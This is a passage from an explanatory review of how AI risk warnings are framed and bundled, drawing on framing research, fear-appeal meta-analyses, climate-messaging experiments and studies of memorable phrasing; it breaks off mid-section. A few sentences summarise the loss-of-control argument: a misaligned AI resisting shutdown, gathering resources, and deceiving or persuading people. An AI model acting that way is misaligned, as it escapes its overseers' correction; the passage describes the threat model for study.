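# How messages about AI risk are framed and combined, and what the evidence shows

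## What framing and bundling mean, and the AI risk messages in use

Some people warn the public that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could escape human control and kill everyone. Others warn about lost jobs, chatbots that harm children, biased software in hiring and policing, autonomous weapons, or the electricity that data centres use. Anyone giving such a warning has to decide which danger to name, how briefly to describe it, and whether to name several at once. Psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers have studied such choices for decades under the name "framing", mostly on subjects other than AI.

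A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some aspects stand out more than others. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that communicators can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement, and propose a remedy. In his example, American journalists covering the Cold War presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

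What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman observed that before the Gulf War, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's aggression: war soon, or sanctions with war likely later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait stayed outside the frame because American elites tacitly agreed not to argue for it. Warnings about AI have similar gaps. For example, a campaigner who proposes retraining as the remedy for job loss assumes that companies will keep building the systems.

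### Same fact in other words, or a different aspect

Equivalence framing means describing the same facts in different words. In the best-known framing experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked university students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, with a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, and 72 percent took the certain option. Another 155 saw the same programmes described in terms of deaths. They chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, with a two-in-three chance that all 600 would, and only 22 percent took the certain option.

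The two certain options are the same programme, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths. The two gambles are also the same as each other, and their expected number of survivors is a third of 600, which is again 200. A person may reasonably prefer certainty or the gamble, but changing the wording from "saved" to "die" gives no reason to switch.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch by how people value gains and losses. Let *v* be the felt value of an outcome, measured from a neutral point where *v*(0) = 0, and suppose that each additional life saved or lost changes *v* less than the one before. Then *v*(200) is more than a third of *v*(600), so people prefer the sure rescue to the gamble. Losing 400 people likewise feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so people prefer the gamble to the sure loss.

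The effect is real but smaller than first reported. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, retested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and the disease problem was among those that held up. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, puts the effect in that study at 53 to 67 percent of its original size. He also tested a coronavirus version on 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 and found a gap of about five percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the other pandemic-era replications he collected found the effect, but none found one as large as in 1981.

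Emphasis framing instead highlights different aspects of an issue, so the two versions contain different information. In an example from *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025), a politician discussing families who lose their homes can talk about children's right to safe housing or about the cost of emergency shelters. About nine in ten of the frames that researchers have tested in political experiments are emphasis frames.

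Nearly all messages about AI risk are emphasis frames. An equivalence frame is easy to construct. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century, which a speaker could restate as a nine-in-ten chance that no such catastrophe happens. But campaigners argue about whether to talk about extinction or jobs. Those are separate claims, which can differ in whether they are true and whether the audience has already heard them.

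This makes experiments on AI messages harder to interpret. If a text about job loss persuades more people than a text about extinction, the presentation may be the reason, or readers may have learned something from one text that they did not learn from the other. Brugman reports that some scholars want to drop emphasis frames from research for roughly this reason, while others reply that politicians and journalists mostly use emphasis frames, so studying only equivalence frames would miss most real political communication. Both are right, but a test of two AI messages is evidence about those two texts, and it takes more work to draw conclusions about "extinction" or "jobs" as themes.

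### Three ways to bundle

A bundled message is a single message, petition or campaign that combines two or more distinct concerns about AI. People who argue over whether bundling works often mean different things by it, because there are at least three ways to do it.

In a list, the speaker names several harms without saying how they connect, so each claim can be true or false independently of the others. An invented example is "AI is taking our jobs, hurting our children and heating the planet, and one day it may kill us all."

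A chain makes one harm the cause of the next: "Firms that replace their staff with AI will hand over one decision after another, until nobody is able to switch the machines off." Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a chain that starts with AI that already exists or is close to release. Fear that a rival country is ahead feeds an arms race, which discourages safety precautions and international coordination and pushes money towards autonomous weapons. Conflict between great powers then becomes more likely, and such a war could push the countries involved towards nuclear or biological weapons. No step requires an AI as capable as a human. They present this as a hypothesis about risk factors, meaning conditions that make a catastrophe more likely without being one themselves, and they do not weigh it against AI's possible benefits.

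A comparison places AI beside another danger, as in "A runaway AI could be as deadly as a nuclear war." This fits the definition of a bundle only loosely, since nuclear war need not involve AI. Other comparisons rank one AI concern against another. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who called the replacement of humans by smarter digital minds a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that these also need urgent attention.

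The forms require a reader to accept different things. A reader might give each of three claims a 70 percent chance of being true. If the claims form a list and are independent, the chance that at least one is true is about 97 percent. If they form a chain, each with a 70 percent chance given the one before, the chance that all three are true, as the conclusion requires, is about 34 percent. A comparison conveys how bad the outcome would be but not how it would happen. These are logical differences, and readers' actual responses may be quite different.

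### The concerns in circulation

Eight concerns make up most of what the public hears about AI risk. The table lists who typically raises each one and the remedy usually paired with it. These are tendencies, and many people raise several of the concerns.

| Concern | Who typically raises it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and extinction | AI safety researchers, some leaders of AI companies | Research on controlling AI; a pause or slower development |
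| Deliberate misuse | Security officials, specialists in biological and cyber weapons | Tests before release; limits on who can use dangerous capabilities |
| War | Arms-control and humanitarian groups | Treaties on autonomous weapons; human control over the use of force |
| Job loss | Trade unions, artists and writers, some economists | Retraining, income support, bargaining rights over new technology |
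| Harm to children | Parents' groups, child-protection charities, legislators | Age limits, design rules for chatbots, legal liability |
| Bias | AI ethics researchers, civil-rights groups | Audits, anti-discrimination law, bans on some uses |
| The environment | Environmental groups, people who live near data centres | Disclosure of energy and water use; planning limits; clean power |
| Concentration of power | Critics of large technology companies, civil-liberties groups | Competition and tax law; limits on surveillance |

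The concerns also differ in their causes. In misuse, the system does what its user wants, and the user is the problem. Loss of control involves a system that does not do what people want. Häggström sets out the argument for this risk in two steps. First, it is possible, perhaps soon, to build a machine far better than people at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking power. Second, unless its developers match its goals closely to human values, such a machine may pursue other goals. It would then have reason to resist being switched off and to gather resources, almost whatever those goals were. Researchers call this matching of goals to human values "alignment". In 2024 Häggström judged that no one had presented a convincing plan for it, which is why many who hold this view also want development to slow down.

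Writers on this subject often say "existential risk", which the public hears as "extinction", but the term is broader. Ord's definition, which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen adopt, covers anything that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, including a permanent dictatorship or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. An extinction message mainly claims that AI could kill all or nearly all people.

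The clearest sign that these concerns are separate is that they call for different remedies. A treaty on autonomous weapons would do nothing about a biased hiring program, and a pause on training larger models would not remove the chatbots children already use. Some remedies help with one concern and worsen another. If companies publish their models for anyone to download, they reduce the control a few firms have over AI but make misuse easier. Other remedies address several concerns at once. A limit on new data centres might appeal to people who worry about water, wages or runaway AI, and they can form a coalition around it without agreeing on the danger.

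### The "safety" and "ethics" camps

Commentators often sort these concerns into two camps, AI safety and AI ethics. Häggström describes the difference as mostly one of emphasis. People in AI safety work on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, while people in AI ethics work on problems caused by present-day systems, such as bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use. The ethics topics overlap heavily with what campaigners call present harms, meaning damage that AI already does or that people expect it to do soon.

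AI ethics and AI safety have different origins. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay against the division, the ethics field grew out of research on algorithmic bias and fairness, critical theory, and the social study of science and technology. The safety field goes back to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, but many of its present members come from the "rationality" and "effective altruism" communities, which want to reduce existential risk. The two groups went to different conferences and argued in different styles. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, on leave at OpenAI to work on safety, said in a November 2022 talk that months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were nearly synonymous, and had since learned that the two communities despised each other.

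The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Many who worked on AI policy objected, often arguing that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms (the distraction hypothesis). People on the safety side complained that their critics dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI with insults instead of arguments. Häggström expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He says he belongs mostly to the safety side, and his finding is an impression from reading, not a count.

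*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* calls the division a false binary, mainly because many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. Whether AI could cause extinction, whether it will soon do most paid work, and whether companies profit from talk of doom are separate questions. Both camps also worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability in the industry. The essay does acknowledge one substantial disagreement, over how likely AI is to get out of control, and much of the quarrel about money and urgency follows from that. "False" is therefore a little strong, although the division is a poor guide to what a particular person believes.

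The usual labels make things worse because they are misleading. "Near-term" suggests that bias will soon go away, and "long-term" suggests that loss of control is far off, though Häggström noted that by 2024 many experts thought the decisive moment could come within the decade. Using "safety" only for extinction implies that discrimination does not threaten the safety of the people who suffer it. Both of the essay's stereotypes also leave out war and harm to children, which the public can understand without having heard of either camp.

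### What a message can achieve

People who say that a message "works" may mean that the audience noticed it, remembered it later, believed it, became worried, understood the danger or did something. Each of these needs its own measure. Researchers can count views or shares to measure notice, and ask people after a delay what they recall. They usually measure belief by asking how likely something is. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked. It differs from salience, which is how readily the issue comes to mind, and how high it ranks, without prompting. A person can report high concern about AI in a survey without having thought about it all month. (Entman uses "salience" more loosely, for how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is.) Understanding means being able to say what the risk is, how it would come about and how it differs from other risks. Mobilisation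 is the step from concern to action, such as signing a petition, writing to a representative or joining a protest.

A frame that changes one of these outcomes may not change the others. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small in the more realistic experiments, in which people saw competing frames. Few framing experiments concern AI, but these results are a reason for caution about treating increased worry as proof that a campaign will lead people to protest.

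Understanding can also lag behind. A short warning that AI could kill everyone may frighten a reader and stay in her mind for months, but she may still picture an army of robots. Häggström calls it naive to think that language models pose no catastrophic risk because they only produce text, since a system without a body could achieve its goals by deceiving and persuading people. She might well sign a petition against armed robots and believe that this addresses the whole risk.

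## What research on other hazards says about alarming messages

Psychologists have studied frightening messages since at least 1953, mostly in public health, on topics such as smoking, cancer, vaccination, dental care and dangerous driving. A smaller body of work covers nuclear power and climate change. People who argue about AI warnings borrow from this research, often without checking it. When researchers tested two opposing claims from this debate on other hazards, neither held up as stated. One is that talk of doom paralyses an audience, and the other is that nobody acts until they are afraid.

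### Dread and unfamiliarity

A safety engineer usually measures a risk by its expected loss, which is the probability of a bad event multiplied by the harm it would cause. A hazard that kills 100 people every year and a hazard with a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of killing a million people both have an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, but most people do not feel the same about them. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts the engineer's approach with the psychometric one, in which researchers ask people to rate hazards on scales and then try to explain the ratings.

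The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein developed this method in the 1970s. They asked people how risky various activities and technologies were, and whether each hazard was voluntary, controllable, new, immediate in its effects, and so on. Many of these answers were correlated, so the researchers could reduce them to two main dimensions, which Slovic described in *Perception of Risk* (1987). "Dread" covers hazards that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal, unfairly distributed and able to kill many at once. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that seem new, invisible, delayed in their effects and poorly understood by science.

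Lay people's ratings of risk followed these qualities, especially dread, more closely than they followed the number of deaths, while experts' ratings closely followed yearly deaths. In a ranking of 30 hazards, American students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. When researchers asked how many people nuclear power would kill in an average year, the lay raters gave low figures. They rated the risk as high because they were thinking about a disastrous year, not simply because they had the usual death toll wrong.

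AI extinction would score close to the maximum on dread because it would kill everyone, including people who never agreed to take the risk, and because loss of control is part of its definition. It would also score high on unfamiliarity, since it has never happened, people can't see it coming as they can a flood, and scientists disagree about it. On Slovic's map it would sit near nuclear accidents. This placement follows from the definitions of the two dimensions, not from a survey. However, people know AI mainly as a product on their phones, which is neither new nor frightening to someone who uses it every day.

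*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which applies the psychometric method to AI, notes that in research on many technologies, people who consider a technology useful tend to consider it safe, and people who consider it risky tend to see less benefit in it. People who hear a warning about AI may therefore treat a helpful chatbot as evidence against the danger, even though a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous.

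Dread can also be reasonable, because a person may have good grounds to object more to a danger that others impose on her than to one she chose. A high score on both dimensions predicts only that people who believe in the danger will worry about it, not what they will do.

### From threat to action or avoidance

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat to the audience. An example is a leaflet that says AI could kill everyone and asks the reader to sign a petition for a pause. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which uses a sequence of judgements to explain why some fear appeals succeed and others fail.

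1. The reader appraises the threat. She considers how bad it would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to her (susceptibility). If either seems low, she feels little fear and ignores the leaflet.
2. If the threat seems both serious and personal, she becomes afraid, and the fear makes her look for a way out. She now appraises efficacy. Would a petition reduce the danger (response efficacy)? Can she do what the leaflet asks (self-efficacy)?
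3. If both answers are yes, she tries to control the danger, and signs.
4. If either answer is no, she tries to control her fear instead. She may stop reading, decide that the risk is exaggerated, or get angry with the people who wrote the leaflet.

In 1953, before the model existed, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described the reactions in its last step. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, these were inattention, aggression towards the communicator, and "defensive avoidance", which includes forgetting the message, losing interest in it, and denying or minimising the threat.

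An extinction message has an unusual profile in this model. It has the highest possible severity. A reader who accepts the claim will also see herself as susceptible, because human extinction would kill her too, but a reader who thinks extinction very improbable will stop at the first step. Self-efficacy is also high, since signing a petition takes a minute. Response efficacy is the weak point, because the reader has to believe both that her signature, added to others, will change what AI companies and governments do and that this change will make AI safer.

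### What the meta-analyses found

Witte's model can be read in a strong or a weak way when a frightening message lacks efficacy, meaning that it offers no remedy. In the strong version, the message backfires and leaves people less willing to act than if they had never seen it. In the weak version, it only does less good than a message with a remedy. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear combined with high efficacy produced the most behaviour change, and that strong fear combined with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses. This result does not settle which version is right, because a message can provoke defensive responses and still have a small positive effect on the audience as a whole.

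*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering 248 independent samples and about 27,000 people. Each study compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a milder message or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Fear appeals had a modest positive effect on average (*d* = 0.29), where *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the fear group scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

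The table gives the results that bear most on warnings about AI.

| Kind of fear appeal | Average effect (*d*) | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Asks for a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Asks for a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Stresses severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
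| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |

Fear appeals with an efficacy statement had about twice the effect of those without one, but those without one still had a positive effect. This supports the weak version of the efficacy hypothesis and counts against the strong one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals backfired on average, but individual studies varied widely. A study of bulimia, with only 22 people in each comparison, found an effect of −0.60 for a low-efficacy message and 1.40 for a high-efficacy one. Even when the average effect is near zero or slightly positive, some people may act on a message while others turn away from it.

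Beyond some point, making a message more frightening stopped helping. Across 21 samples that compared high fear with moderate fear, the difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. This is consistent with a modest gain or a modest loss, and doesn't support the idea that the most extreme claims have the most effect. Messages that stressed both severity and the reader's own susceptibility had an effect on behaviour, as distinct from attitudes and intentions, but messages that stressed only severity had no clear effect on it. For AI, this suggests that repeating how bad extinction would be may achieve less than explaining why a particular reader should think it could happen.

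A later meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), separated the two kinds of efficacy. It combined 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants and covered only intentions and behaviour. The average effect was similar, at *d* = 0.31. Telling people that the recommended action works increased the effect, but telling them they could do it made no detectable difference.

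This would be a problem for AI campaigns, which can make actions easy much more readily than they can show that the actions work. However, the evidence is weaker than it appears. Most of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis came from studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues had already collected, so the two meta-analyses are not independent. Only one of the studies in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection varied the two kinds of efficacy separately. Four-fifths of the messages concerned health, where people can usually do what the message asks, so telling them they can may add little.

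Researchers still disagree about when fear appeals work. The encyclopedia entry *Appeals* (2022) concludes that they are effective only when people perceive high efficacy, which is a stronger claim than either meta-analysis supports. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as efficacy. A reader may perceive high efficacy even if the text contains no efficacy statement, because they may already know what to do. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a continuing argument in which opponents hold that fear triggers defensive reactions and works only in rare cases, while supporters point to the positive average effects.

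The opponents' strongest evidence is about behaviour. One stricter meta-analysis, which Bigsby and Albarracín cite, found an effect on behaviour of only 0.11 across eight comparisons, too small to distinguish from zero. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, a frightening flipchart about tetanus did no better than one without the fear appeal.

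### Doom messages in 63 countries

Climate change resembles AI extinction more closely than tetanus does, since no one can prevent it alone. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 kinds of climate message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each participant to one message or to a control group that read a literary passage. One message used "doom and gloom" descriptions of the consequences of climate change to make people feel bad.

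The researchers then asked participants whether they believed climate change was a serious threat, whether they supported policies such as carbon taxes, and whether they would share a piece of climate information on social media. As a fourth measure, participants could do a tedious task, screening numbers for a particular pattern. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant completed, up to eight.

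The doom message produced the largest increase in willingness to share, at 12.1 percent. None of the 11 messages increased tree planting compared with the control text, and the doom message and three others appeared to reduce it. The doom message therefore encouraged an easy action but appeared to discourage one that took more effort. Participants agreed to share a fact about how eating less meat and dairy cuts emissions, so the result shows their readiness to pass on related information after reading about doom, not whether they would spread the doom message itself.

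The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, so tired or busy participants may have had less time left for the task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some negative effects remained, but five other messages now appeared to increase planting. About half of all participants completed all eight pages, which left little room for any message to raise the score. The experiment is good evidence that alarm did not increase effort in this setting, but weaker evidence that it reduces effort in general.

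Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that messages about terrible consequences may have made planting a tree seem pointless, which would be low response efficacy in Witte's model. They did not test this, and their other results partly conflict with a simple explanation based on despair, because people who supported climate policy more strongly also planted more trees.

The effects also depended on what people already believed. Among participants with low to moderate belief in climate change, the doom message reduced support for climate policy, although it increased sharing even among sceptics. Average belief in the study was about 86 out of 100, so the average effects could be a poor guide for a campaign about a danger that fewer people accept.

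A field trial with the protest group Extinction Rebellion had a more encouraging result for a small step towards action. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) showed different posts about local climate talks to more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Posts that told people to come got more clicks than posts that asked them to, especially when shown with images of climate damage. These alarming images were paired with one specific, easy thing to do. Clicking on a post doesn't mean someone attended, though, and the effect was strongest in Birmingham and weakest in Cardiff.

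Persuading people that their actions can help with a collective problem takes more than telling them "you can do it". The supplement to Goldwert and Vlasceanu's *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions* describes a message written for this purpose. American participants are asked whether letters to officials, donations and marches can help against climate change, and are then given reasons to think so, such as the record of earlier campaigns. An AI campaign could use the same format, but it would have fewer past successes to cite.

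### Does making a danger feel near lead people to act?

"Psychological distance" is how far away something feels. Its four dimensions are time, place, how unlike oneself the affected people are, and how hypothetical the event seems. Communicators are often advised to reduce this distance, for example by showing what a warmer climate will do to the reader's own town. The same advice might seem to apply to AI extinction, because for many people it is hypothetical and in the future.

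In the 63-country experiment, the message that made climate change feel closer increased belief in it more than any other message, though only by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. It also increased policy support, but it was one of four messages that appeared to reduce tree planting. Earlier research is just as mixed. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) summarises reviews which report that researchers measure this sense of distance inconsistently, and that people who feel closer to climate change usually engage more but sometimes do not. The reviews also report that most people already regard climate change as real and immediate, in which case messages can do little to make it feel closer.

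Two papers from 2026 used AI to write personal stories meant to make a danger feel closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks a participant about her life, drafts the beginning of a story in which a policy failure affects her, and suggests phrases while she writes the rest. In the first experiment, 1,007 Americans either wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training, read an expert's story about a girl cured by new cancer research, or used the system to write about something irrelevant. In the second, 894 people followed the same procedure for a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their hypotheses and analysis beforehand.

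The stories made both dangers feel closer by similar amounts, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations compared with the expert's text, but they changed policy attitudes much more for satellites than for science funding. Attitudes on satellites moved by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's text and 0.67 compared with irrelevant writing. Attitudes on science funding moved by 0.16 and 0.10 in the same comparisons, and the 0.10 could easily be chance.

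Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected larger effects for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. They also changed the attitude questions between the experiments, which makes the two results harder to compare. The stories tended to have larger effects on people who knew little about the subject, so they might work better for an unfamiliar danger such as loss of control over AI. But the researchers measured only what people said, and even the questions about action asked only whether participants would be willing to oppose funding cuts.

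Powdthavee and colleagues did measure a choice that cost participants money, though only a little. They gave American parents either a factual report on two possible climates in 2050 or an AI-written letter, which came from either a stranger living then or the parent's own future child. The parents could then donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Both letters increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations. The child's letter did no better than the stranger's. Exploratory analysis suggested that the letters made the better future seem less likely.

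The analysis covered the 1,654 parents who read both scenarios, out of 2,422 who passed the quality checks. More of them came from the factual group (659) than from either letter group (515 and 480), so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable. A small effect on donations is still possible, because the estimated increases were three and four percentage points and their margins of error were larger.

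*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which compared many strategies, found that making the issue personally relevant by telling people their own carbon footprint also failed to change their behaviour. Together, these studies show that a writer can make a distant danger feel near, and that doing so can sometimes change opinions, but they do not yet show that it leads people to act.

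### Writing to what people misunderstand

Nearly all the studies above ask people to rate their worry, support or intentions. These ratings don't show what people think the danger is. The engineer Granger Morgan, with Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman, developed a method that starts with that question and described it in *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (2002). A "mental model" here is a person's picture of how a hazard works.

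In this method, researchers first work with experts to draw a diagram of what causes the hazard, what harm follows and where someone could intervene. They then interview a few dozen lay people, starting with an open request such as "tell me about radon" and following up on whatever people mention, to avoid suggesting answers. They give a questionnaire to a larger sample to estimate how common each belief is. The writers compare the answers with the diagram and draft a text that supplies the links people missed and corrects the mistakes that matter for decisions. Finally, they test the draft on new readers and revise it.

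Radon shows why the interviews are useful. It is a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. Some people interviewed believed that radon would contaminate a house permanently, as they thought other radioactive materials would. In fact it decays within days, and better ventilation can solve the problem. An expert would hardly think of correcting this belief, yet it destroys response efficacy, so a homeowner who holds it has no reason to test for radon. When the researchers compared leaflets based on their method with an official one, readers of the new leaflets were much better at working out what the owner of a contaminated house should do.

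That last test distinguishes the method from most message research. Readers have to explain or infer something, and researchers score their answers against the diagram. If a worried reader pictured an army of robots and saw no link between the robots and the policy the campaign proposes, a mental-models interview would reveal both within minutes.

The diagram is harder to draw for AI extinction than for radon, because the experts who draw it need to agree on most of it, and AI experts disagree about whether some of the links exist. Researchers could mark those links as disputed and test whether readers understand the disagreement. This would measure whether people understand the argument for the risk, not whether their beliefs about the risk are correct. Neither better understanding nor worry guarantees that people will act.

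### Stating small or disputed probabilities

Words such as "could", "possible" and "serious risk" mean different things to different people. In 1951, the office of Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 percent. Later experiments on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found that readers interpret such terms as closer to 50 percent than the panel intends. The panel uses "very unlikely" for chances below 10 percent, but many readers think it means a higher chance. Printing the number beside the word narrows the range of interpretations.

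Two phrases for the same probability can also direct readers' attention differently. "There is a small chance" prompts readers to think about how the event might happen, while "it is unlikely" prompts them to think about why it will not. Numbers avoid much of this vagueness, but they can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that estimates of "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability of an AI catastrophe, are personal judgements made without a standard method. "Doom", like "existential risk", can also cover outcomes other than extinction.

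An invented example shows how much a writer can change the reported risk without stating anything false. Ten experts estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a hundred years. Five say 1 percent, four say 10 percent, and one says 55 percent. The mean is (5 × 1 + 4 × 10 + 55) / 10 = 10 percent. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth ranked estimates, is 5.5 percent. Without the 55 percent estimate, the mean falls to 5 percent.

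A campaigner can write that ten experts put the risk at one in ten on average, while an opponent can write that half of them put it at one in a hundred. A 10 percent risk over a century can also be given as about one in 950 per year, if the yearly risk stays constant, and that sounds much less urgent. A writer could show the disagreement by saying, "Of ten experts, five put the chance at 1 in 100, four at 10 in 100 and one at 55 in 100." Using the same denominator makes the figures easier to compare, but the sentence is longer than a slogan, and people may leave out details when they repeat it.

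In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces an audience's trust, as communicators sometimes fear. Using facts such as unemployment figures, they found that a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal admission of uncertainty reduced it more. But their ranges described uncertainty about measured quantities, and readers might take a range of expert opinions on AI, from 1 to 55 percent, as a sign that nobody knows.

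### Where the comparison with other hazards breaks down

Most of the hazards in this research have known frequencies. Doctors can count the smokers who die of lung cancer, and a sceptical smoker can look up the figure. Nobody can check an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI against past cases, so the audience has to judge the argument or the people making it. Findings about how people respond to established facts may therefore apply poorly to messages about AI risk.

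Health messages also usually recommend something that protects the person who does it. Someone who gets a tetanus vaccine is safer whatever her neighbours do. No comparable action protects one person from an AI that kills everyone. Her safety depends on companies, governments and other voters, and reasonable people disagree about which policies would help. This seriously limits how well the meta-analyses apply to AI risk, because the kind of efficacy that made a difference in them was response efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.06 for the 11 comparisons on environmental topics, where individual action also does little by itself. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 across 13 samples on environmental and social topics, so even the closest comparisons in this research don't settle how large the effect is.

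The climate experiments avoid some of these problems because they concern a collective danger whose worst effects lie ahead. But climate campaigners can point to measured temperatures and a scientific consensus, and most participants in the 63-country study already believed them. Campaigners who warn that AI could cause extinction often have to introduce the danger, argue that it is real and propose a remedy to people who may be hearing the claim for the first time.

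## How short phrases about AI catastrophe spread

People often first hear that AI could cause extinction in a short phrase, such as a headline, a book title or a line from a post a friend shared. Before the phrase reaches them, other people have to remember it, want to share it and repeat it more or less accurately. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but mostly with topics other than AI.

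### Memorable wording

A line may become famous because of who said it or when, rather than how it is worded. To isolate the effect of wording, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues (2012), in *You had me at hello*, took lines from about 1,000 film scripts that users of the Internet Movie Database had listed as memorable. They paired each with an unlisted line of the same length, spoken by the same character at nearly the same point in the film. This gave them about 2,200 pairs.

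The memorable line had more unusual word choice than the other line, judged against ordinary newspaper text, in about 60 percent of the pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Its grammar was at least as ordinary as the other line's. Memorable lines were also easier to use outside their original scene, with fewer words such as "he" or "they" that refer to something said earlier, and more present-tense verbs. A collection of 431 advertising slogans resembled the memorable lines more than the others, although the resemblance in word choice was slight.

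These effects are modest. A computer program that used all the features together picked the memorable line 64 percent of the time, while six people who had not seen the films averaged 78 percent. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues expected short lines to be more memorable than long ones, so they kept the length equal within each pair. The study therefore can't show that short lines are more memorable.

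"Paperclip maximiser" and "p(doom)" fit the finding about rare words. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" uses common words, but it is in the present tense and doesn't mention a company or year, so people can apply it to any new system.

### Emotions that make people share

For *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, Berger and Milkman (2011) collected all 6,956 articles that appeared on the New York Times home page during three months of 2008. A fifth made the newspaper's most-emailed list. Raters judged how much anger, anxiety, awe or sadness a sample of the articles evoked, and the analysis controlled for each article's length, its author's fame and how long it had spent in prominent positions.

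An article one standard deviation above the average for anger was 34 percent more likely to make the New York Times most-emailed list. The increase was 30 percent for awe and 21 percent for anxiety, but sadness made an article 16 percent less likely to appear. Berger and Milkman argue that anger, awe and anxiety rouse people to act, which includes sharing, while sadness makes them less inclined to act. In a small experiment, 45 people read one of two versions of a story about an airline that damaged a band's guitars. Readers of the more infuriating version rated their willingness to share it at 5.7 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.4 for the milder one.

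Positive articles did better than negative ones overall. Practical usefulness helped about as much as awe.

A warning about extinction could make one reader anxious, another angry at the companies taking the risk, and a third sad. On this theory, the first two would share it and the third would not. In the climate experiment in 63 countries, a gloomy text increased willingness to share, which is consistent with the theory, but the researchers didn't test which emotion was responsible. Berger and Milkman's data are also from 2008, when readers were choosing articles to email and recommendation algorithms had less influence on what people saw.

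### What retelling removes

In a diffusion chain, one person passes information to a second, who passes it to a third, and so on. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) describes an experiment with 15 such chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a widely used antibacterial chemical, and then discussed it with the second.

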